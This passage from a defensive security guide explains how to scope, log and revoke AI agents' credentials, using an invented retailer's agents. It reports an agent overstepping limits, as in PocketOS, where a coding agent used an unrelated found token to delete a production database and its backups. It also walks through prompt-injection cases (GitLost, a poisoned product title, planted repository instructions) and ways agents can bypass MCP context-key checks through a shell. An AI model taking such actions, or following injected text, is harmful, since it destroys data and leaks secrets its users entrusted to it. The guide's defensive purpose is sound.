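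AWS's trust policy for this role also has a gap, because it accepts any valid ID token issued for one application and doesn't name the agent. Any program that obtains the clerk's ID token could get the same credentials, including a second agent behind the same chat application. The retailer can narrow this gap by registering a separate application for each agent, because AWS compares the token's audience with the one in the trust policy.

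### Targets that check only the user

A token that identifies both the user and the agent helps only if the target service checks both. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* states that services can base their decisions on both identities, but its example needs only the user's. In it, an employee asks an agent for her benefits summary, and the HR application applies its existing rules and returns what she would see if she opened the application herself.

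AWS's worked example with Salesforce, a customer database, follows the same pattern. The configuration sets the actor token to "None", and the code requests no particular scopes. Salesforce identifies the employee and returns the records she may see. It could perhaps identify the agent from the registered connection AgentCore uses, but not if several agents share that connection.

This solves the shared-role problem, since users can't get more through the agent than they could directly, but it only partly solves the borrowed-credentials problem. If the retailer connected Report to its HR system this way, an injected instruction could make Report read the clerk's payslip, because the system checks only the clerk's permissions. This is still safer than a borrowed login, because the token works for one service and the agent never holds the clerk's password. To restrict Report itself, the retailer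 has to request narrower scopes or put a gateway in front of the HR system that checks the agent's name.

Some data stores can't check the user either. In AWS's example, the agent also searches a collection of documents, and the agent's code adds the department filter because AWS's access policies can't check that filter. For stricter separation, AWS suggests a separate collection for each department.

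Two requests through Report are enough to test whether a target checks both Report's permissions and the clerk's: one for something that Report may see but the clerk may not, and one for the reverse. The target should refuse both.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose Report passes the clerk's figures to a Chart agent, which needs more detail and queries the sales service itself. Scott's rule is that an agent shouldn't hand over all its permissions just because it hands over a task. For access to the clerk's data, that gives

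allowed = permissions(clerk) ∩ permissions(Report) ∩ permissions(Chart) ∩ what the subtask needs

Each handover can shrink this set but never enlarge it. This rule suits authority that comes from the user, but it would be too strict to apply to everything Chart does. For example, Chart may have to save image files, which Report can't do. Chart's own role can grant that permission, provided it doesn't give access to anything the clerk isn't allowed to see.

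The sales service also needs to know who is in the chain. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes how Uber lost track of this. An on-call engineer asks one agent about an alert, a second agent finds that the alert has the wrong threshold, and a third proposes a code change. The change carries the third agent's name, and nobody can trace it to the engineer.

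Uber now issues a new token for every handover:

1. The machine or container that runs the agent proves its own identity with a SPIFFE certificate.
2. The agent's software asks a central token service for a token to call the next agent, and includes the token that came with the incoming request.
3. The token service checks a registry to confirm that this agent may run on that machine. A compromised program therefore can't claim to be any agent it likes.
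4. The service issues a token that lasts a few minutes and works for one destination. It lists everyone so far, such as the engineer, the on-call agent and the investigation agent.
5. The last agent presents its token at a gateway in front of Uber's tools, which can apply rules to the engineer and the agent together.

Thousands of Uber's agents use the system. Mathew and colleagues report that 99% of token exchanges finish within 40 milliseconds, so 30 exchanges in a row would usually take less than 1.2 seconds. Adapting the agents that Uber had already built was harder, because a single agent that skips the exchange breaks the chain. Uber put the exchange into a standard software library and is moving the older agents to it.

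Listing everyone in the delegation chain doesn't limit what any of them can do. If the investigation agent has broad access of its own and the gateway checks only the last name in the chain, the engineer can still use the agent to get data he couldn't open himself. To prevent this, either the gateway must apply a rule that covers the whole chain, or the token service must narrow the scope at each exchange.

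### Standards for chains of agents

RFC 8693 allows a token to list earlier actors by nesting one `act` claim inside another. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard doesn't specify how to build such a list, preserve it from one exchange to the next or verify it. An earlier version by Prasad and colleagues notes that the standard treats prior actors as informational only. Two companies following RFC 8693 could therefore handle the same chain differently, and Uber had to adapt the standard for its own use.

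Their proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It gives each piece of work an identifier that stays the same throughout. It adds an agent to the chain only when that agent acts towards the next agent, so Chart doesn't join the chain just by receiving a token.

A company then has to decide how to prove the chain and how much of it to show. It can trust the token service to report the chain correctly, or have each agent sign its own step so that an auditor doesn't have to rely on the token service alone. It can show each recipient the full chain, a selected part or only the current agent. Hiding earlier agents protects confidential relationships, but a recipient can't apply a rule about an agent it can't see. Inside one retailer there is little to hide, so showing the full chain makes sense.

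The latest version dates from June 2026 and expires on 17 December unless a new one replaces it. Mathew and colleagues work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka, which suggests that large companies want such a standard, but the IETF may not adopt this one. Their draft follows others, including "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization" and the work of the IETF's WIMSE group.

A further draft covers agents that cross from one application to another. *Cross App Access (XAA)*, from Zuplo, which sells a gateway for this, describes two exchanges. First, the application sends proof of the user's login to the company's identity provider and requests a grant for one target application. The identity provider checks company policy and returns a short-lived grant. The application then presents the grant to the target's authorisation server, which issues the access token. The company can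 therefore decide in one place which applications may connect to each other, and it doesn't have to track down a departing employee's connections service by service.

### What MCP's rules cover

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, so its rules govern a large share of these tokens. Authorisation is optional in the July 2026 version. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for connections over HTTP and tells developers not to use them for tool servers that communicate through standard input and output, as local ones usually do.

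Where the rules do apply, they bind each token to one server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject any token issued for a different service and must never forward the token it received. If Report calls a sales server that needs data from the warehouse system, the sales server must get a separate token for that system. Without these rules, a token stolen from one tool could give access to others.

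*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six refinements in the July version of MCP, all familiar from ordinary OAuth. Several keep an agent that deals with many servers from mixing them up. For example, if a reply names its issuer, the agent's software must check that name, and it can't reuse its own credentials with another authorisation server.

One of the six conflicts with least privilege. When an agent needs more access partway through a task, its software should keep the scopes it requested earlier and add the new ones. This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs during a long task, but permissions can accumulate during the session. The retailer can limit this by starting a new session for each question.

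Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not follow the current rules. A company can test whether each server follows the most important rule by sending it a valid token made for a different server. A server that accepts the token isn't safe to connect.

MCP's rules cover agents themselves in much less detail. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), the protocol's lead maintainers, acknowledge that authorisation still assumes a person who approves access in a browser. That doesn't suit an agent that runs while its user is away, or one that passes narrower authority to a sub-agent. The maintainers have made agent identity and delegation a priority for future versions, and want servers to recognise agents through existing standards rather than pasted keys.

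Browser approval also tires people. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* warns that employees who have to authorise every tool separately start to approve requests blindly. An MCP extension, stable since June, lets the company set access centrally instead. Carleton (2026) reports in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that employees then reach all their connected servers through a single login, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting the extension. Employees see fewer prompts but no longer decide which tools may use their access, so the company's central policy has to be narrow.

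### A valid token for an unwanted action

Suppose the finance director asks Report to compare the stores' results. An outside seller has hidden an instruction in a product title telling Report to post every store's sales in the internal channel, and Report follows it. Every check passes because the token is genuine and names the director and Report, who are both allowed to read all the figures and post in the channel.

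The token proves that the director signed in and used Report, but not that she wanted this post. The exchange in AgentCore is designed to avoid asking for her consent a second time, so she never approved any particular action. Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of a request's contents from their draft, and signing every step in the chain wouldn't change the outcome here. The chain lists the director and Report because they passed the request along, but it omits the seller, whose text determined what happened. Conflux, by contrast, is designed to record everyone whose text influenced an action.

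When the director asks the question, the injected instruction can reach the sales of 40 stores and post them to the channel, but when the clerk asks the same question, it can reach only one store's sales and can't post them. The product title containing the instruction is in the data whoever asks, so the seller only has to wait for someone senior to ask.

The retailer can therefore limit the agent to the permissions a question requires, even if the person asking has more. A sales question requires only read access, so the chat application can request a token with `sales:read` alone before the model sees any data. The agent's attempt to post a message then fails, even when the director asked the question. If she wants something posted, she can approve the exact message.

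Mathew and colleagues suggest that Uber's tokens could one day also carry the intent of a request, so that a gateway could compare an action with what the user asked for. Trusted software, not the model, would have to record that intent from the director's own words. Even then, "compare the stores' results" doesn't make clear whether Report may look up profit margins or last year's figures, so someone would have to judge that for the gateway.

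## Keep other credentials out of the agent's reach

The limits described so far apply only to the credentials that a company means an agent to have. An agent that can read files or run commands may find others, such as an API key in a settings file, and the service behind the key will usually accept it from anyone. An agent's real access is therefore its role plus every credential it can find or borrow:

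real access = permissions(role) ∪ permissions(c₁) ∪ … ∪ permissions(cₙ)

The terms c₁ to cₙ are the other credentials within the agent's reach, and ∪ means that the agent can take any action that is in at least one of the sets. The agent's own permission boundary and session policy shrink only the first set. If Refund found an engineer's key, the boundary on Refund's role would not limit requests made with that key.

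### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was supposed to be working in staging, where developers try out changes before release. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted the backups.

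According to Crane's account, quoted in The Daily WTF, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume and creating a new one. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting company. Crane didn't know that the token also worked for everything else in Railway's API, including deletion.

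Railway's version agrees on the main points. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, while the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, and now allows 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API too (Railway, 2026).

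A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens cover different amounts of a customer's system, and a customer can limit a project token to one environment. As Abdelwahab describes them, though, none of the three is limited to one kind of operation. If the domains belonged to production services, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, and might still have let the agent delete the database there. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would have been more reliable, and the 48-hour delay would have made the mistake easy to reverse.

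No attacker took part in this. The agent made the kind of logic error that AWS warns about.

### Where the extra access comes from

At the invented retailer, suppose the engineer who owns Refund uses a coding assistant on her laptop to improve the `create-refund` program. The assistant isn't one of the retailer's three agents and nobody has given it a role. It could still find access in four places:

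| Source | On the engineer's laptop | What the assistant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in session | She has signed in to AWS as an administrator | Replace `create-refund` with a version that has no 200-euro ceiling |
| Files and environment variables | A settings file contains a key for the payment system | Pay out money without using `create-refund` at all |
| The build system | She may change code that the build system deploys automatically | Get altered code into production under the build system's role |
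| Tools with more powerful access | A GitHub tool holds a token for all the company's code | Read other teams' private code |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program at startup. Developers often use one to supply a key. In the last row, the assistant never needs to see the token because it can ask the tool to act. The code interpreters in Unit 42's AgentCore case gave agents the same kind of indirect access.

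Keys in files are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. The survey covered only published files, so it is weak evidence of how many keys are on private laptops.

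Coding agents may also increase the number of exposed keys. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at twice the rate of human developers' changes in 2025. The assistants may not have caused the difference, since people may use them more for new projects or when they have less experience handling secrets.

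A build system tests and deploys code automatically when somebody changes it, so it often holds production credentials that aren't on the developer's machine. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes how attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to reach such credentials, with no AI agent involved. They added an automated job to every repository a token could open, and the job exposed that repository's secrets. The security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches (separate lines of changes to the code) from over 850 compromised accounts. Organisations' existing jobs also ran on some of those branches and took on AWS roles.

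A coding agent with permission to push code could reach build secrets by a similar route, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. Short-lived credentials don't prevent this if a job on any branch can request them. A deployment role's trust policy should therefore accept only jobs from named branches, and changes to those branches should require human review.

### Coding agents on developers' machines

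A coding agent needs a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, to test programs and search through code. The commands normally run under the developer's account and can open most of what the developer can. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has keys in its environment and reads repository documentation in which someone has planted instructions. The agent runs the commands the instructions call for, and those commands inherit the keys. The keys are then sent out in a network request, even though every tool has worked as designed.

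Skills that run locally get the same access. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls this "ambient authority", meaning that a program can use any credentials in its environment without being granted each one. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem.

Telling the agent not to look at secrets doesn't help much. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, a command that prints an environment variable puts the variable's value in the plaintext transcript. Local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) also inherit the variables.

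Claude Code has settings that hide secrets, but each covers only some of the ways an agent could reach them. One removes chosen environment variables and blocks chosen files for commands in the sandbox, a restricted area for running code. It doesn't cover the built-in file tools, or the hooks and local MCP servers, which run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. Another setting removes secrets from the environment of every program Claude Code starts, including hooks and local MCP servers, but it doesn't hide keys stored in files.

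An attacker needs only one unprotected route to a credential. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code for GitHub's build system removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but didn't isolate its file-reading tool in the same way, so that tool could still read them. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Microsoft still advises treating any AI workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted GitHub content and also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally.

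Hiding more files makes the agent less useful. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes secrets kept in fixed places, such as cloud logins and keys for remote machines, from those in files that software recognises by name. The fixed places can always stay hidden because ordinary projects rarely need them. A project's `.env` file belongs to the second group. It often holds both passwords and harmless settings, so hiding it may stop the program from running. One option in the paper is to hide the fixed places in every mode and hide files by name only where this doesn't disrupt work, which leaves some secrets readable.

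The engineer can avoid part of this choice by putting only test keys in `.env`. With a test key for a simulated payment system, the assistant can run the program, and anyone who steals the key can't use it to take money.

### A separate profile for the agent

An AWS profile is a named set of login settings on a developer's machine. AWS recommends creating a role for the coding agent with fewer permissions than the developer has, and giving that role its own profile. The developer enters the profile's name in `mcp.json`, the file that configures the agent's MCP servers. The servers then use the agent's role even while the developer is signed in as an administrator.

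This step depends on the developer's cooperation, as AWS acknowledges. If she enters her own profile instead, any permission boundary the company sets on her role to limit the agent will also restrict her own work. With a separate role, the company can set a tight boundary that affects only the agent.

Giving the assistant its own profile also doesn't stop it from using the others. If the administrator profile is on the same laptop, the assistant can select it in a shell command. The retailer should run the assistant in a container or virtual machine that has only the agent's profile. The engineer can then sign in as an administrator outside that environment, review the changes and do the final deployment herself.

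### AWS's context keys and the shell

Some companies will let agents use developers' roles anyway. AWS offers a partial safeguard for them in its managed MCP servers, which AWS itself runs. When an agent calls AWS through one of these servers, AWS adds two context keys to the request, pieces of information that a policy can test:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any managed MCP server.
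- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server.

The caller can't forge either key, because AWS adds them inside its own service. The invented retailer could attach this statement to the engineer's role:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoRefundChangesThroughMCP",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-central-1:123456789012:function:create-refund",
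  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

If the assistant tries to replace the refund program through the managed server, AWS denies the request, even though the engineer's role otherwise allows it. When she deploys a new version herself, her request doesn't include the condition key, so the denial doesn't apply.

The key is also absent when the assistant runs AWS's command-line program in a shell. AWS states this limit itself. The request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials, and nothing in it shows that an agent made it. The only dependable protection on that path is a role that lacks the permission:

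| Who makes the change, and how | Engineer's role with the denial | Agent's role, without permission to change functions |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, from the command line | Allowed | Not used |
| Assistant, through a managed MCP server | Refused | Refused |
| Assistant, through a shell | Allowed | Refused |

The keys are more useful in an allow statement on the agent's own role. AWS gives an example that allows operations on its Kubernetes service only if they come through that service's MCP server. A shell command under the same role would lack the key, so the statement wouldn't allow it. This blocks shell commands under that role as long as no other policy grants the same access, but the assistant could still use a different credential that it finds on the machine. The engineer also can't put this restriction on a role she needs for direct work, because it would block her commands too.

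MCP servers that a company runs itself don't add these keys. The company has to change the server so that it assumes a role with a session tag, such as `AccessType` set to `AI`, and write policies that check the tag. AWS points out that the program requesting the role sets the tag, so the company has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code. An agent can use the shell to get around these tags in the same way.

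### Removing long-lived keys

Anyone who finds a long-lived key can use it until somebody revokes it, so the first step is to stop storing such keys wherever the platform offers an alternative. On AWS, the agent's profile can obtain temporary credentials. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent in GitHub's build system, used to need a stored personal access token. GitHub announced in June 2026 that they can now use the build system's built-in token (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*).

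Railway's MCP server also stores no token on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the server uses short-lived tokens. But an agent that also has a shell can bypass the server and call Railway's API with any token it finds, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

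Developers therefore have to delete the old keys as well as adopt the new method. Copies of a deleted key may remain in the code's history or in a transcript, so the service that issued the key should revoke it.

### Brokers that hold the secrets

Some services accept only a fixed key. A secret broker lets an agent use such a service without seeing the key. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a design for healthcare, puts the broker in a separate container beside the agent:

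1. The agent's software sends its request, without a key, to the broker at a local address.
2. The broker checks the destination, the size of the request and the number of recent requests.
3. It adds the key and forwards the request to the outside service.
4. It returns the response to the agent.

An attacker who controls the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Once the company shuts off the agent's access to the broker, the attacker can no longer use the key. The broker must tie each key to one service. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the broker send the key to an attacker's server.

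The broker also has to run outside the agent's process, because text that takes control of the agent can also take control of safeguards inside that process. *Agent Authenticator* lists in-process safeguards among the causes of past incidents.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of a similar design. The test program sent GitHub a request with no credential, and GitHub answered as if to a signed-in user, so the vault had added the credential on the way. The program then searched for the credential in 20 environment variables and 12 places where credentials are often stored, and found nothing. All 16 probes gave the expected result. They support the claim that the program couldn't see the credential, but they don't measure how much harm an agent could do by sending bad requests through the vault.

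*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of coding agents, still considers brokers an open research direction. It notes that secrets can leak in output that nobody saves, where tools that scan stored code would not find them. A broker helps by keeping the key out of that output.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. In an ordinary GitHub build job, every program can read the secrets in the environment and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent instead runs in its own container behind a firewall. A proxy holds the key for the language model, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent can only propose changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks the changes, limits their number, and removes secrets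 and unwanted web addresses.

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on a workflow of this kind. The workflow read new issues in a public repository and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's private repositories. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma posted an issue that looked like a request from sales leadership and asked for the contents of certain files. After the researchers tried several wordings, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and published it.

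mcp.directory's *GitLost* identifies an MCP server as the component that leaked the data. The broker kept the token secret, but the attacker didn't need it because the agent could use the token's authority by asking the server to read private files. The check on outgoing comments didn't prevent the leak either, perhaps because a private README can be confidential without containing a password or a link.

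Like the GitHub connector that Willison criticised, the workflow had all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no fix in code. That is true of the injection, but an organisation can still limit what the agent reads. According to GitHub, the agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and needs an extra token from the organisation to read other private repositories. The `allowed-repos` setting determines which repositories the agent may open, and if it is not set, the agent may open everything the token covers. Setting it to `current` would have kept this agent out of the other private repositories. Leaving out the extra token would have been safer still, because the limit would not have depended on one line of configuration.

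GitLost was a demonstration, and Noma doesn't appear to have found anyone using it against a real organisation. InfoQ reports that Noma advises restricting what agents can disclose in public. A workflow that has to compare public issues with private code could post its answer to an internal page, for a maintainer to review before replying.

### Network access and general-purpose tools

Network limits help when an agent does find a key. If the engineer's assistant can connect only to the model provider, the code repository and a few package sites, it can't use a payment key or send the key to an unknown server. An allowlist like this is safer than a list of blocked sites, because nobody can list every address an attacker might use.

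However, harmful requests can also go to allowed addresses. In GitLost, the data got out through a GitHub comment, and the attackers in the Gheist campaign downloaded secrets through GitHub's API, so neither needed a suspicious domain. A network rule blocking Railway would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but the company couldn't have used that rule if the staging task required Railway. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached other organisations' systems during tests, so companies shouldn't assume that a test environment is sealed.

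The simplest protection is to remove tools that can do almost anything. AWS recommends removing shells and code execution from agents that can do all their work through MCP servers. This also makes AWS's context keys much harder to bypass. Mail, Refund and Report don't need a shell, so the retailer shouldn't give them one. Their containers should also hold only the credentials their software needs, in case someone tampers with a library.

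The engineer's assistant does need a shell, so she should test what it can reach. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests planting a fake secret under each kind of name that the software is supposed to hide, then checking that no command can read it. She can try the same with the file tools and local MCP servers, and check that no administrator profile is available. The paper also recommends running ordinary tasks, such as the project's own tests, under the new restrictions. If those fail, developers will be tempted to switch the protection off.

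## Log, review and revoke access

The engineer's planted secret shows what her coding assistant can read on the day of the test. A month later, she may have installed another tool, and a colleague may have widened a role to clear an error. Someone at the retailer therefore has to keep checking that the limits hold. They also need to trace any action to whoever caused it, and to revoke an agent's access quickly when something goes wrong.

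### Tracing one disputed refund

Microsoft says a log entry for an agent needs to include the agent, its role and effective scope (what the role could do after every cap is applied), the action, the resource and the time. If the agent was acting for a user, the entry should name that user. The entry also needs an identifier that links it to others from the same piece of work. It helps to add the rule, approval or record that justified the action.

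Suppose the invented retailer's accountant questions a refund of 140 euros on order 48213, because nobody can find the returned jacket. The logs contain these entries:

| Time | Who acted | Action | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Mail's software, under Mail's role | Labelled ticket 5512 "refund due" | Email 88120, which belongs to that ticket |
| 09:14:03 | Ticket system | Opened case 7731 for order 48213 | The label |
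| 09:14:05 | Dispatcher | Obtained 15-minute credentials for Refund | Case 7731 |
| 09:14:09 | Refund, under its data role | Read order 48213 | Session policy for case 7731 |
| 09:14:12 | Refund, under its data role | Called `create-refund` for 140 euros | Session policy for case 7731 |
| 09:14:13 | `create-refund`, under its own role | Paid 140 euros | Return status "received", which warehouse employee W-27 set the day before |

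The user field is empty in every entry because no employee asked for this work. The case number links the last five entries, and the ticket system's entry also records ticket 5512, which connects them to the email.

The customer's email opened the case, but the payment depended on a warehouse scan, so the accountant should ask W-27 about the parcel, which may have belonged to another order. If the customer's own account had set the return status, the retailer would have found a flaw in how it checks refunds. The log entries can't show whether the email contained a hidden instruction, so the retailer has to keep the original email for someone to read.

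Each system should write its own log entry, and no agent should be able to edit or delete the log. On AWS, the dispatcher can set the "source identity" of Refund's credentials to the case number. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can change this value afterwards and that it persists if the session takes on another role, whereas a session name can change.

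By default, CloudTrail would not record Refund's two entries because they count as "data events". AWS recommends turning on logging for these events, including those for AgentCore's memory, gateway and runtime. Investigators can then filter the log by the agents' role names.

### Why the model's replies are not enough

Many teams already log the model's output. Microsoft warns that such a log looks like an audit trail but is useless for forensics if it leaves out the tool calls, their scopes and the decisions of the systems that received them.

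Only the payment system's entry can establish that money moved. Refund's model might write "I have refunded 19 euros" after requesting 190, report a payment that `create-refund` rejected, or follow an injected instruction to describe the payment as a routine check. A poisoned tool could also use the credentials without the model writing anything. The model's replies are still worth keeping because they may help explain why it requested a refund.

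Even complete logs can leave an investigation unresolved. Microsoft describes incidents in which investigators know which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call, because nobody had decided whether the agent was acting under its own identity, on behalf of a user, or as some mixture of both.

### How permissions grow

Refund's role can start out exactly right and be too broad a year later, partly because of how people fix access errors. Suppose an engineer renames `create-refund` and Refund's next call fails. The quickest fix is to let Refund call every function. AWS describes the result of such fixes as steady privilege creep that no single review catches, presumably because each grant looks small and has a reason.

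Pilot projects cause larger jumps in access. A team gives an agent an administrator's role to get a pilot running, the pilot goes well, and customers start to depend on it. Narrowing the role could then break the service. Microsoft calls this pattern the fastest way to create long-term risk.

New tools bring permissions, which may remain after the tools are gone. AWS notes that agents' access can drift much faster than employees' because teams keep adding tools, prompts and ways to connect agents. It therefore lists relying on annual or post-incident reviews, a habit carried over from human accounts, as a common mistake.

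The interval between reviews matters in a simple way. If a role gains m unnecessary permissions a month and each review removes them all, a review every T months leaves an average excess of

average excess = m × T / 2

If an agent gains one unnecessary permission a month and each review removes them all, it holds an average of 6 unnecessary permissions with annual reviews and 1.5 with quarterly reviews. Real reviews miss some, so the actual averages will be higher.

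### Reviewing an agent's access

A review of Refund could go like this:

1. The owner brings the agent's written purpose and its current list of tools.
2. The reviewer lists what the role can do after every cap, then adds access from policies on tables and functions, credentials in other systems, and other agents that Refund can start.
3. The reviewer runs an unused-access report and asks the owner about each permission on it. A permission stays only if the owner can name the task that needs it.
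4. The reviewer looks at the remaining permissions together, across all systems.
5. The sponsor signs and dates the decision, and the team removes the rest.

Microsoft also wants mandatory re-approval whenever a workflow changes materially. Giving Refund a tool that sends emails should therefore trigger an immediate review, even if the last one was only a week ago.

An unused-access report shows which permissions a role hasn't used during some period, but not why. AWS points out that reviewers may be unable to tell a forgotten permission from one a team is keeping for a planned feature. It is safer to remove the permission and grant it again when the feature is ready. The report also has the same two weaknesses as a policy generated from logs. It lists necessary permissions as unused if the agent rarely needs them, and it misses permissions that the agent uses but shouldn't.

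The fourth step exists because administrators usually review one system at a time. In Microsoft's example, an agent can reach email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data and take actions that no one authorised as a whole. If the agent has five permissions in each system, its 20 permissions form 190 pairs, and separate reviews of the four systems would miss the 150 pairs (79%) that span two systems.

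Most pairs of permissions are harmless, and the reviewer can use the Rule of Two to look for dangerous ones. For example, the Report agent reads private sales data and posts in an internal channel. If a team also lets it browse the web for competitors' prices, it can read hostile pages and send sales figures out by including them in a web address. The new permission looks trivial to whoever manages web access.

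### Why disabling a role may not stop the agent

Suppose someone notices at 10:00 that Refund is paying false claims. An engineer edits the trust policy so that nobody can take on Refund's data role. Credentials the dispatcher obtained at 09:55 still work until 10:10, because AWS checks the trust policy only when a program requests the role.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke issued credentials before they expire. But AWS evaluates the permissions behind them at every request, so the engineer can make the credentials worthless by denying everything they might do. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button for this, "Revoke active sessions", which attaches a policy to the role. Its main part looks like this:

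```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T10:00:30Z" }
  }
}
```

The policy denies every action to credentials issued before the stated time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that start while the change is spreading through its systems. Credentials issued after that time still work, so if the dispatcher is still running, it will give Refund new ones for the next case and the false payments will resume. Besides pressing the button, the engineer also has to stop the dispatcher or change the trust policy.

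Deleting the permissions from the role is weaker than an explicit deny, because a policy on a table or function may still grant access. AWS also warns that policy changes may not take effect for a few minutes.

Both methods stop every session under the role, which is another reason not to share a role between agents. To stop only case 7731, the engineer can deny requests whose source identity is that case number. None of these steps cancels a payment that `create-refund` has already started, because that program runs under its own role.

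Other platforms need separate checks. In *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents*, Velida describes an agent in his health-tracking project that runs under Microsoft Entra Agent ID. He writes that disabling its blueprint immediately invalidates all the agent's tokens, but he gives no measurements. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time would still accept it after the blueprint is disabled, so the retailer should test each service that takes such tokens.

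### Exposure from 15-minute and 12-hour credentials

A thief who copies a set of credentials can use them until they expire or someone cuts them off:

exposure = the smaller of (time left on the credentials) and (time to notice + time to cut off)

If nobody notices the theft, a stolen 12-hour credential can work for 48 times as long as a 15-minute one. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime can use it for an average of 6 hours if it lasts 12 hours, or 7.5 minutes if it lasts 15 minutes.

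Suppose the thief can use Refund's credentials from inside the invented retailer's network, pays 30 false refunds an hour of 200 euros each, and has enough open cases to keep doing so. The last column applies the cap of 20 refunds in 24 hours.

| Lifetime | Loss if nobody notices | Loss if the retailer cuts off access after two hours | Loss if nobody notices, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,400 euros | 1,400 euros | 1,400 euros |
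| 12 hours | 72,000 euros | 12,000 euros | 4,000 euros |

If credentials are short-lived, a slow response does no extra harm when an attacker has stolen a copy. But they don't help against an attacker who keeps injecting instructions into new cases, because each case gives the attacker fresh credentials.

The lifetime of temporary credentials is worth setting explicitly. AWS gives a default of one hour for a role session in a security blog post, but 12 hours for temporary credentials in general on its page about disabling permissions.

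### Timing a revocation

Microsoft recommends practising revocation in the same way that a company tests any other feature, including the repair of whatever the agent did wrong. The retailer could run this drill in a test environment:

1. Start a Refund session that reads a test order every five seconds, and note the time.
2. Tell the support desk that Refund is paying false claims. Don't warn the engineer on call.
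3. Let the engineer stop the dispatcher and revoke the sessions.
4. Record the last successful read. The time since step 2 is the result.
5. Wait two minutes and request new credentials for Refund. The request should fail.
6. Repeat the reads with any other token Refund holds, such as one for an outside service.
7. Reverse a batch of test refunds and bring Refund back into service.

Finding someone who is allowed to act may take much of the time. On AWS, the engineer needs the `PutRolePolicy` permission, which can also be used to give a role more access, so nobody should hold it permanently. The drill should therefore include obtaining it through just-in-time access. At the last step, legitimate users of the role may keep getting errors because AWS's command-line program keeps old credentials until they expire or the user clears its cache.

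A retailer that wants access to end within five minutes fails the drill if it takes twenty, even if every command worked.

### Tests that should fail

Another way to check the limits is to attempt things that they forbid. These tests use the invented retailer's rules:

| Attempt | What should refuse it |
|---|---|
| Mail calls `create-refund` | AWS, because Mail's role doesn't allow it |
| Refund reads an order from another case | AWS, because of the session policy |
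| Refund requests 201 euros | `create-refund` |
| Refund requests a second refund for the same order | `create-refund` |
| Refund edits its own policy | AWS |
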